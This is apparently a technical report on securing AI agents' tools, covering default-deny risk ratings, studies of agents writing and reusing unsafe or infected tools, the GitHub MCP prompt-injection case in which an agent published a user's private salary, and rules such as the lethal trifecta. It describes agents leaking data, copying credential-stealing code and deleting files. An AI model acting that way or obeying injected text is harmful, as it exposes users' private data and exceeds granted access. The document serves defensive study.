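Under a default-deny policy, a company can assume the worst about a tool on each dimension and lower its risk rating only when it has evidence. The weakest evidence is the tool author's own claim, in a description or an annotation. The company can raise a rating on that claim alone, but can lower one only if it trusts the author.

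Code analysis is better than annotations because it examines the tool itself, but its results apply only to the version examined and depend on the analyser. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested an analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser detected problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not process JavaScript properly. A clean result may therefore mean only that the analyser could not process the code.

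Code analysis also works poorly for remote servers. By August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only remotely, according to Afsar. Even if the operator publishes the code, the company can't confirm that the server runs the same version. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that a live server may differ substantially from its public listing because of its version, its settings or extra software around it.

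A company can instead run the tool in a sandbox and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. In the test on vulnerable servers, this method gave high risk scores to at least two of the JavaScript servers that code analysis had scored at zero. Observation can prove that a tool does something harmful, but not that it never will. The productivity-suite server in the Deadbugz campaign, for example, would have passed a short test.

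A limit that the runtime enforces, such as a sandbox with no network connection, is the strongest evidence because it holds whether or not anyone has understood the tool. But the limit has to fit the threat. For example, restricting postmark-mcp to Postmark's own service would not have stopped the hidden copies. With a remote server, the company can limit only what it sends, not what the operator does with it.

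### Classifying the PDF converter and a contact exporter

Suppose the office assistant finds two new tools. One is the PDF converter it needs, which runs locally. The other exports the company's customer contacts and can send them over the network. Its author has labelled it read-only, which is arguably honest because it doesn't change the contacts.

| | PDF converter in a sandbox | Contact exporter with network access |
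|---|---|---|
| Effect | Creates a new file | Copies contacts to another place |
| Reversibility | Staff can delete the file | Nobody can recall the contacts once they are sent |
| Data reached | One invoice | Every customer's details |
| Who can supply the input | Staff, and anyone whose text appears in the invoice | Anyone whose text the model reads, if the model chooses the destination |
| Where the output can go | One folder | Any address on the internet |
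| Strongest evidence | Limits enforced by the runtime | The author's label |
| Reasonable decision | Allow without asking | Refuse |

A policy based only on the read-only label would prompt the employee about the converter and let the exporter run without a prompt, which is the wrong way round. VS Code's exception for sandboxed servers could remove the needless prompt, but the exporter would still run without one. The severity scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar weakness. It gives a weight of 1.0 to read-only tools that use an external service and 2.5 to tools that make reversible changes, so it would rate the converter 2.5 times as severe as the exporter.

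The converter's good rating depends on its sandbox. If the assistant installed the same program with the employee's full privileges, the company would have to assume that the program could read all the employee's files and send them anywhere. The company would need to review the code, or at least have a person approve the program, before its first use. With a remote converter, every invoice would go to the converter's operator. No sandbox on the company's side could prevent that, so the company would have to decide whether to share its invoices with that operator.

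An administrator at the company could make the exporter acceptable by removing its network access, having it write to a local file and limiting it to the names and addresses a task needs. These changes would lower its rating for both data and output, provided the assistant had no other tool, such as email, that could send the file on.

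## The Misevolve experiments: tools an agent writes for itself

The PDF converter and the contact exporter each had an outside author, so the company could at least check who had published them. If the assistant writes the converter itself, the only description comes from the model that wrote the code, which is the weakest grade of evidence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents save and reuse tools they wrote themselves. The agents behaved unsafely in about two thirds of the runs, even though nobody had tampered with the tools.

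### How an agent builds its own library

The design comes from Voyager, the Minecraft agent mentioned earlier. For each task, the runtime searches a library of saved functions and shows the model the few whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the task. The model uses one of them or writes a new function. The runtime runs the code and saves any new function with a description, so that it can retrieve the function for later tasks. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since applied the design to software engineering.

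An agent usually saves a function because it worked and looks reusable. That doesn't show the function will be safe with different inputs or for a slightly different job.

### A web-address check that was good enough once

In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The agent writes a function that checks only the end of the site's name, and the agent saves it as an MCP tool. Later the user supplies a list of addresses and asks which ones belong to their stated domains and where to redirect the rest. The agent reuses its function on the list, which includes a malicious look-alike address.

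| Site name | Belongs to example.com? | The function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | Yes | Yes |
| shop.example.com | Yes | Yes |
| example.org | No | No |
| malicious_example.com | No | Yes |

A safe version would accept only the domain itself or a name that ends with a dot followed by the domain. The flaw was present from the start but had no effect until somebody supplied a hostile address. In the second task, an attacker could use the flaw to send a website's visitors to the attacker's page.

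Other saved tools did what their first user wanted but were unsafe when reused. In a test system, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to make two folders identical, and the agent wrote a tool that did this, deleting any extra files from the second folder. When the user later wanted to update one database settings file in the live system, the agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted all the other settings files there. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in postal codes and ages, which can together identify a patient.

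### Results on creating and reusing tools

The main experiment used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different known type of weakness in code. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive with a file path that pointed outside the chosen folder. The researchers told the agents they would earn a reward for creating helpful tools, and did not mention security in the instructions.

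Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated whether the agent had handled the second task safely. It classified each unsafe case as either a flaw in the saved tool or unsafe use of a sound tool, such as skipping a check.

| Model | Unsafe overall | Saved tool was flawed | Sound tool used unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
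| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76%, and the average was 65.5%, or 131 of 200 runs. The differences between models mean little, because each was tested on only 25 cases and the best and worst were five cases apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, also judged the runs. Human experts rechecked its verdicts on GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B and mostly agreed with them, but the researchers report no such check of its verdicts on itself.

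All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better. Shao and colleagues also report no comparison in which the agent had to write new code for the second task. The experiment shows that agents with tool libraries often act unsafely, but not how much of that behavior comes from reusing tools.

### Results on adopting malicious tools

In a separate experiment, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. They gave each project to an agent as text and asked it to turn the project into an MCP tool. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused 0.3%, or a single sample. The paper's introduction gives the rate at which agents failed to reject such tools as "nearly 93%", but that was the best model's rate, and the average was about 97%.

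The researchers' instructions made failure more likely by telling the agents to rely mainly on each project's introductory README file and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers told the agents to assess the project's safety first, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could evidently find much of the hidden code when asked to look. They still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects, and the researchers don't report how many clean projects the models would have refused under the same instruction.

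### EvoMal: copying harm into a new tool

An agent can also bring malicious code into its library without adopting the tool that contained it. Wu and colleagues gave agents a library of 232 harmless tools and eight planted ones. Each planted tool did a useful job, such as running tests, but also contained code, presented as required, that collected passwords and access keys. The agents had to write new tools for 153 real software problems and could read the library's tools as examples but not call them.

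Depending on the model, the agents copied the planted pattern into a new tool on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control run without the malicious parts. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the test server that stood in for the attacker's. The researchers chose problems related to the planted tools, which raised the rates. Over the full set of 500 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the pattern on 25.8% of tasks, compared with 41.8% on the selected ones.

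The copies could then serve as examples for later tasks. In another experiment, the researchers removed the planted tools after the first round and, in each round, replaced half of the remaining library with tools the agent had written. Three of the six models kept producing infected tools. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate reached 68% by the fifth round. DeepSeek V4 Pro had copied the pattern most often at first, but its infection died out because its tools were too specialised to be retrieved for later tasks, whereas a malicious tool spreads more easily if it has the general usefulness that makes a tool worth saving.

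The researchers added a four-line warning to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to distrust code presented as mandatory and to write only what the task needed. This cut copying to at most 1.8% in the main attack. With vaguer advice to be careful, DeepSeek's copying rate was still about 30%. The specific one also worked when the researchers reworded the planted tools, but they did not test attacks tailored to the warning's exact wording.

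### Flaws in tools written for safety

A tool can be insecure even when an agent is asked to write it for security purposes. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes guardrail tools, which are small programs that inspect an agent's planned action and report whether it looks dangerous. The system saves these tools, combines them with older ones and reuses them.

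The instructions for writing the tools named ten types of weakness to avoid, but on average more than 20% of the first drafts contained at least one of them when the system ran on DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Among the tools GPT-4o wrote for smart-home and similar devices, the share was 50%. One first draft of a tool meant to protect a user's genetic data could write sensitive information to a log file. Attackers can't always exploit such weaknesses, but genetic data in a log file is at risk of leaking.

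The tools were useful despite these flaws. On 252 test cases, GPT-4o judged actions correctly 78% of the time with a saved library and 63% without one. The system had built that library while working through the same cases, so the gain on new cases might be smaller. Still, a company that bans self-written tools gives up some benefit.

### Why an allowlist has no hold on these tools

An allowlist usually identifies a tool by its name, publisher or version. When an agent writes its own tool, it chooses the name and is the publisher. No registry keeps a fixed copy of each version, so the agent can rewrite the file and keep the same name. Approving "scripts written by our assistant" would approve every script it writes from then on.

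The allowlist can't separate a good converter from a bad one, because it permits all of the assistant's scripts if it has an entry for running scripts and refuses them all if it doesn't. A denylist does no better. Wu and colleagues tested one that contained the name of every planted tool, and it flagged none of the 275 infected tools the agents wrote.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a self-written tool comes with no outside audit trail. They studied Hermes, an open-source agent that improves itself as it works. Hermes's security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that used the self-improvement route.

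Pinning a script by its hash does work, but somebody or something must first decide whether the code deserves approval.

### Review before saving

Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before it enters the library, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues tested a similar check. Their system runs each new tool in an isolated container, and a model then looks for the ten types of weakness. If the model finds one, it repairs the tool and checks again, for up to three rounds. The system discards any tool that still fails.

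Human security researchers examined samples of the tools without seeing the model's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools (24%) before repair and 26 of 360 (7%) after it. The model had missed 12 of those 86 tools. The same underlying model writes and audits the tools, so it may overlook the same mistake twice, although Yang and colleagues call its audit independent.

A review must also come before a tool's first run. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that rejected infected tools when the agent tried to save them. The filter kept all of them out of the library, but the agents had already run the code, which had contacted the test server on 49 of the 153 tasks. The filter also relied on recognising a particular pattern, so when the researchers renamed one function, infected tools got through almost as often as with no filter.

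Even a perfect review at this point would have missed the problem in 62 of the 131 unsafe runs in the Misevolve experiment, because in those runs the saved tool was sound and the agent misused it. For example, a reviewer would have had no reason to reject the folder-matching tool, because its first user wanted it to delete files.

### Tests at each reuse

Shao and colleagues also suggest having a model recheck a tool against the new task before each reuse. Of the four safeguards, only this one directly targets the folder-matching mistake. A trial run that listed the planned deletions would have shown that the tool was about to remove far more than one old settings file.

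The tests have to come from the new task. ProbeID, the method described earlier for detecting changed tools, repeats old tests and compares the answers. The web-address check would pass because the function had not changed and the old tests contained no look-alike addresses, so someone would have to think to add one.

None of the studies discussed here measured how well this works. It would also make every use slower and more expensive, which removes part of the reason for saving a tool. A company could limit the checks to tools that delete, send or publish something, or to cases where a tool handles a new kind of data.

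### Expiry after the task

The runtime could instead delete each self-written tool when the task ends. The domain check would then not be reused in a second task, and an infected tool could not serve as an example for later tools. But the agent would have to write a new function each time, and new functions can have flaws too. Deletion also would not prevent harm during the first task. If the planted tools stayed in a shared library, the agent could copy them again later.

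Wu and colleagues propose a less wasteful version that applies default-deny to the library. New tools go into a quarantine area that the agent can't search, and enter the library only after a trusted reviewer signs them. They support this with a mathematical proof rather than an experiment. If the agent can't forge the signature and the reviewer never signs an infected tool, copies cannot spread through the library, although the first infected tool can still run once.

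If the office assistant writes a converter for a single unusual invoice, that tool could expire the same day, but one that staff will need every month is worth reviewing and recording like any other approved tool.

### A sandbox that adds no new access

If the assistant's new script runs with the employee's full privileges, the assistant has gained access that nobody approved, merely by writing a script.

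A sandbox can prevent this by giving the script no more access than the assistant already had. It can usually give less, as with the sandboxed PDF converter. Wu and colleagues used similar limits to keep their experiment safe. The malicious tools could find only fake passwords and contact only a server on the same machine.

A sandbox does not detect mistakes in the actions it permits. The web-address check needs no files or network access, so it would run in the strictest sandbox and still return the wrong answer, which the agent would then act on with its approved tools. A sandbox that lets a script write to the live settings folder normally also lets it delete files there. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions and a tested way to restore them, which would help with the deleted settings but not with medical records that had already been sent out.

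### Whether only the sandbox matters

One could object that saved tools don't deserve this much attention. An agent that may run any code already has every tool it could write, so a saved script gives it nothing new. Deleting the script or requiring approval for it achieves little, because the agent can write it again or run the same code without saving it. On this view, the company should spend its effort on the sandbox.

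This is right about what the agent is able to do, because approving or refusing individual scripts doesn't change that as long as the sandbox stays the same. A company that reviews every saved script but lets the agent run unsaved ones with full privileges has very little protection.

But the contents of the library affect what the agent is likely to do within that limit. In the EvoMal experiment, the planted tools gave the agents no new permissions, yet they led agents to write and run code that collected passwords. Cleaning the library would have reduced the harm without changing the sandbox.

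Saved code can also run outside the sandbox it was written for. A script written in a session without network access might later run in a session that has it, or on a colleague's computer if the company shares its library. The runtime would have to store the original limits with the script and apply them each time, or require new approval before running the script in a different environment.

The objection also depends on the agent needing to run arbitrary code. A coding agent usually does, so its sandbox has to provide most of the protection. But an assistant that handles invoices may not need to, and if the company gives it no general tool for running code, it can't write its own converter and a default-deny policy can work as usual.

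## The GitHub server case: permitted tools that are dangerous together

An agent that can't write its own tools can still do harm by combining approved ones. Invariant Labs, the company behind the WhatsApp demonstration, showed this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. A stranger's bug report led the agent to publish its user's salary, even though nobody had tampered with the server or its tools and the agent made only calls that the user's account allowed.

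### How the private data got out

GitHub stores code in public and private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to this account through the GitHub server, with a single grant of access that covered all the repositories. They then planted a prompt injection in an issue in the public repository and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

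| What the agent did | Why the account allowed it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | The user had asked for this | A stranger's instructions entered the model's context |
| Read the private repositories | They belonged to the user | Private data entered the context |
| Opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository | The user may propose changes there | Anyone could read the private data |

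The pull request included the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but many choose "always allow". Even a careful user might have approved the first two calls, since coding agents often read their owners' repositories.

Pinning the server or checking its tool definitions for changes would not have helped, because neither had changed. The weakness was that the agent's access was too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

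A credential limited to the Pac-Man repository would have kept the private data safe, but a developer who works on several projects would have to keep switching credentials. Invariant Labs instead proposes a runtime rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent had read the planted issue, the runtime would have refused its request for a private repository. The rule compares the repository named in each call because the same tool can read both public and private files.

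The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. Because it covers only GitHub calls, an agent with an email tool could still send out the contents of the one repository it had open. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules.

### GitHub's response

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, since its code had no flaw. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no direct reply from GitHub to the report, but GitHub added several protections over the next few months.

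In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and access keys. This closes a common route for theft, but the scan would miss a salary because it doesn't look like a password or key. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. The text of the planted issue was visible, so this change would not have stopped the attack either.

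An optional "lockdown mode", introduced at the same time, fits the case better. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code, so it should have hidden the stranger's issue. But it also stops the agent from helping with bug reports from the public, which are a large part of what a public issue list is for. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the check also had a flaw on servers shared by several users, where it relied on the first user's identity for everyone.

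A similar failure appeared in another GitHub product in July 2026. Levi reports in *GitLost* that the security company Noma, testing on its own repositories, got an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to post the contents of a private repository in public. The workflow could read other repositories and post public comments, even though GitHub's security guidance already recommended narrow permissions, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The GitHub MCP server was in read-only mode, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, but the workflow gave the agent another way to post.

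### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the GitHub server supplied all three by itself. An email account does too, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send replies. Even a tool that loads images can send data out, because the web address it requests can contain stolen information.

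Willison advises people to avoid the combination altogether rather than trust a filter to detect malicious text. A filter that catches 95% of attacks is a poor defence if the attacker can keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, supports this. According to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), they tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

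Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, meaning stored data or settings, or communicate externally.

An office assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, looks up customers and sends email has all three. The company could give it only documents written by staff, keep the customer records out of its reach, or have a person approve each email. Meta would also accept limiting the emails to trusted recipients. Being an existing customer isn't enough to make a recipient trusted, because a dishonest customer could plant text in a document and receive another customer's details.

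The rule applies to a session because a new session starts with an empty context, so the stranger's text is gone. But if the assistant saved that text in a note and reads the note the next day, the text is back in its context. Splitting the work between two agents can create the same problem. One agent might read strangers' emails and write summaries, while another reads the summaries, looks up customers and sends replies. Each agent seems to have only two of the properties unless the company treats the summaries as untrusted too.

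Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping such links before the agents start work. The map has an arrow from agent A to agent B if B can read something A can write, or if the two can exchange messages. It leaves out links whose potential reach across the organisation falls below a threshold the company sets. A reviewer then considers each agent's permissions together with those of the agents it can influence. The proposal is a mathematical model with an illustrative example, and Parisel does not claim that every arrow represents a real flow of data.

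### Harm without theft

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. In Yao and colleagues' notes experiment, described earlier, models deleted tax records without any data leaving the system. The Rule of Two covers this case because deletion changes state.

| Case | Attacker's text reaches the model | Private data or sensitive system | Sends data out | Changes state | Lethal trifecta | More than two of Meta's properties |
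|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Note title that led to deleted tax records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Folder-matching tool used on live settings | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| postmark-mcp sending invoices written by staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Willison welcomed the wider rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher, replied that the rule's second property covers access to any system that matters, not just private ones. An agent without that property can therefore change things only in places such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

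Ayzenberg's answer works only if people read "sensitive" broadly. An administrator might reasonably leave the company's public website off a list of sensitive systems because it contains nothing confidential. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can edit the site would then pass the test, even though a prompt injection could make it delete every page.

Neither rule covers an agent's own mistakes, as the folder-matching tool from the Misevolve experiments shows. A larger example came to light in September 2026, when the research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub. Coding agents had used public workarounds to share screenshots, according to *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026). *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the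 images included billing records. Apparently no attacker had prompted the agents to do this. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as an addition to least privilege.

### Counting the combinations

To find dangerous combinations by reviewing them one at a time, a company with *n* tools would have to check *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

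| Tools | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 27 | 351 | 2,925 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Enabling just two groups of tools on the GitHub server, for repositories and pull requests, gives an agent 27 tools, so it can quickly reach 40. Reviewing every combination of three among 40 tools, at five minutes per combination, would take about 820 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Adding one more tool would create 780 new combinations.

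Even these figures are too low, because the order of calls matters and each group of three has six possible orders. The GitHub demonstration also depended on which repository each call named, so a list of tool names alone would not have revealed the danger.

Enabling fewer tools reduces the risk. Since December 2025, users of the GitHub server have been able to enable individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub's example enables only two, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests. An agent with only those GitHub tools could not have opened the pull request in the demonstration, though it might have sent the data through another server.

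Classifying each tool by what it does also reduces the work. Suppose that 8 of the 40 tools read private data, 5 others read text from strangers and 6 others send data out. They form 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 dangerous groups of three, and a single rule against the combination covers them all. When the company adds a tool, it has to classify only that tool. The `openWorldHint` annotation described earlier is too coarse for this classification.

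### ToolGuardian's rules over sequences

*ToolGuardian*, a research system from July 2026, separates the facts about a tool from the rules that determine what it may do (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026). The facts come from up to four sources: the tool's description, a record of its requests to the operating system, trial runs with stand-ins for outside services, and analysis of its source code. If a tool contacts a network address that its description doesn't mention, the system records the mismatch as a fact too.

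The rules are written in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states conditions and software called a solver works out what follows. The system applies the rules when deciding whether to admit a tool, and again when the agent calls it for a particular task.

In the paper's main example, an agent has a tool that reads a database and another that updates projects on GitHub. Both are harmless, and the system admits them because neither one both reads sensitive data and sends data out. The task also permits each call. But the runtime blocks the sequence under a rule that amounts to this:

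block if call *i* comes before call *j*, *i* reads sensitive data, *j* changes something on an outside service, and the task has no exception for such a transfer

The same rule would stop the GitHub demonstration if the system recorded the private repositories as sensitive. It would also stop some legitimate work, because the printed version checks the order of the calls but not whether any data passed between them. For example, an agent that looked up a customer's address and then closed an unrelated bug report on GitHub could trigger it. Somebody would have to write an exception for each task that needs both steps.

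Ravindran and Deochake tested admission on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The variants kept the original descriptions.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools admitted with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Adding operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Adding trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
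| Adding source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Descriptions alone didn't help distinguish malicious tools from harmless ones. Source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also showed that two harmless tools had powers the rules treated as too dangerous. No harmless tool was admitted without restrictions.

The system judged calls during a task correctly in all 20 test scenarios, including eight with several steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. Their tests with some rules removed are more informative. Without the rules about sequences, a version written in ordinary code still judged all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four dangerous sequences. A version that used a language model as the judge also got all 20 scenarios right with full instructions. Without the explicit rules, it got 15 right, blocking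 four harmless scenarios and allowing one dangerous one.

The scenarios were short, whereas a real agent might summarise private data, save it and send the summary much later. The simplified admission rules printed in the paper also admit any tool that no rule rejects, including one with no recorded facts. A default-deny version would require evidence about a tool before admitting it. AgentCap, another research system, also has rules against combinations.

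### Whether an agent can gain a dangerous right

ToolGuardian's sequence rules govern how an agent uses the rights it already has. An agent that installs or writes tools may also gain new rights, and a company might want to know in advance whether the agent could ever gain a particular one, such as the right to send customer records to an outside address. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

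Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out one or more basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or deletes a row or column. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some series of commands can put it in a cell that did not have it.

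Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every starting table and set of commands, whether a given right can leak. They showed how to write commands that imitate any computer program, using the table as the program's memory and adding rows when it needs more. The chosen right leaks only if the imitated program reaches its final step. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

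The question becomes decidable if no command can create rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite and an algorithm can in principle check every table the commands can reach. This may still be impractical, since 4 kinds of right, 3 rows and 10 columns give 2^(4 × 3 × 10) = 2^120 possible tables, or about 10^36.

The question is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. That limit is too strict for most real systems, which create a file and assign its owner in a single step. Banning deletion alone does not make the question decidable, as Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978. Allowing creation does not always make it undecidable, though. In 1977 Lipton and Snyder published a fast test for the "take-grant" model, which lets programs create new programs but has only a few fixed rules for passing on rights.

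An agent that creates tools adds rows and columns to the table, so a company can't assume it has the easy, finite case. It may still be possible to analyse the company's own system, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every system, and many particular systems are easy to prove safe.

For example, suppose a script can never have more rights than the agent that wrote it, and no command can give either of them more. The agent's first script then has no right that the agent lacks, and neither does any script created by that script, so the agent can't gain new rights by writing more tools. This is the sandbox described earlier, which adds no new access. The argument fails if the agent can install a tool that comes with its own password or connects to a server with wider access, so those installations need separate approval. A default-deny runtime can also refuse any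 change that it can't show to be safe, though it will refuse some harmless changes too.

Such a proof would not have prevented the theft in the GitHub demonstration. The agent had the right to read the private repositories and to post in the public one from the start, so the theft did not require any right to leak.

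## Capability inventories and the official guidance that asks for them

A capability inventory lists every tool an agent can reach, where each tool came from, which version is running and what it can do. Someone could have noticed the GitHub agent's dangerous mix of rights before the attack, but they would have needed a list of its tools and what each one could reach.

Several government agencies recommended parts of this in 2026. The most widely backed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

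### The joint guidance

The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and limiting agents to an "approved allow list of tools and versions" that someone regularly checks. Anything not on the list, including a different version of an approved tool, is denied by default. A separate registry covers the agents themselves. An agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it gets no access, and someone periodically compares the registry with the agents actually running.

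The agencies also warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give an agent more access than intended. An outdated list can do this by keeping an entry for a tool that nobody should still use. An incomplete list can do it only if the runtime permits whatever the list omits, in which case the policy isn't default-deny.

Stored approvals are another concern. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component and, because the agent relies on its earlier approvals, can use account functions that should have needed a new check for each request. The agencies recommend checking every request against a central policy while the agent is running.

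None of this guidance is binding. The agencies present it as best practice and general material, not legal advice, and set no penalties. It could still become an obligation, for example if a customer wrote it into a contract. The joint guidance addresses its recommendations on tools mainly to developers and vendors, and suggests that companies running agents consult them when choosing a product. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An assistant that emails invoices to customers arguably goes against that advice, whatever tools it has.

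### How the NSA's and Singapore's advice differs

The NSA, which helped write the joint guidance, published its own advice on MCP in May 2026. It argues that MCP spread faster than its security developed. The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, makes authorization optional, and leaves audit logs largely to each developer. The NSA therefore wants organisations to build the missing controls around the protocol, such as sandboxes, signed messages and checks on each tool's inputs and outputs.

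The two documents ask for different records.

| | Joint guidance | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agents based on language models | Systems that use MCP |
| Main record | Registry of third-party components, and an allowlist of tools and versions | Inventory of deployed MCP agents and tools, with versions, patch history and known security concerns |
| Main use of the record | Deciding what an agent may use | Finding affected tools when someone discloses a flaw |
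| Logs | Tool use and results, in a form people can read | Exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of results |
| Finding what is missing from the record | Compare registered agents with running ones | Scan the network for unauthorised MCP servers |
| Bill of materials | Consult US guidance when buying an agent system | No recommendation |

A log with a readable copy of every result helps an investigator, but the office assistant's log would then contain customers' names and invoices, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the originals. A hash takes little space and reveals almost nothing, but it can only confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original. Neither kind of log would have exposed the hidden copies of emails that postmark-mcp sent. The agencies acknowledge that a tool may act where an organisation cannot monitor it.

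*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines. The agency released it for public consultation, according to its page dated 17 June. It is written for system owners, so it applies more directly to a company with an office assistant than the joint guidance's advice on tools does. Singapore's approach is also voluntary, since the companion guide the addendum supplements offers measures that owners "may consider".

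### What a software bill of materials leaves out

The US guidance that the agencies recommend to buyers covers the software bill of materials, or SBOM. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, describe an SBOM as a machine-readable record of a program's components, their versions and their dependencies on one another. An SBOM is useful when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component. For example, postmark-mcp needs five other packages, and a company with an SBOM could quickly check whether it had a faulty version of any of them.

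But a list of components doesn't show what they let an agent do. The bills of materials for versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would probably differ only in the version number, because the malicious line of code needed no new component. Neither bill would have to list the tool's ability to send email.

An SBOM also leaves out everything that depends on how a company sets up the tool. Two companies could run the same version of GitHub's MCP server, one with a credential for a single repository and the other with one for all its repositories. Their SBOMs would be identical, but only the second company would have the weakness that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Hao and Tan add that a reviewer also needs to see the descriptions and input rules an MCP server gives the model, because they influence the model's behaviour.

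### Three bills of materials for agents

Researchers have proposed several extensions of the SBOM to fill these gaps. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, an open-source program that examines skills and the settings files for MCP servers. One of its commands produces an Agent Skill Bill of Materials in CycloneDX, a format that many companies' compliance software can already read. Another produces a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything installed. Bhardwaj specifies the lockfile's fields in full.

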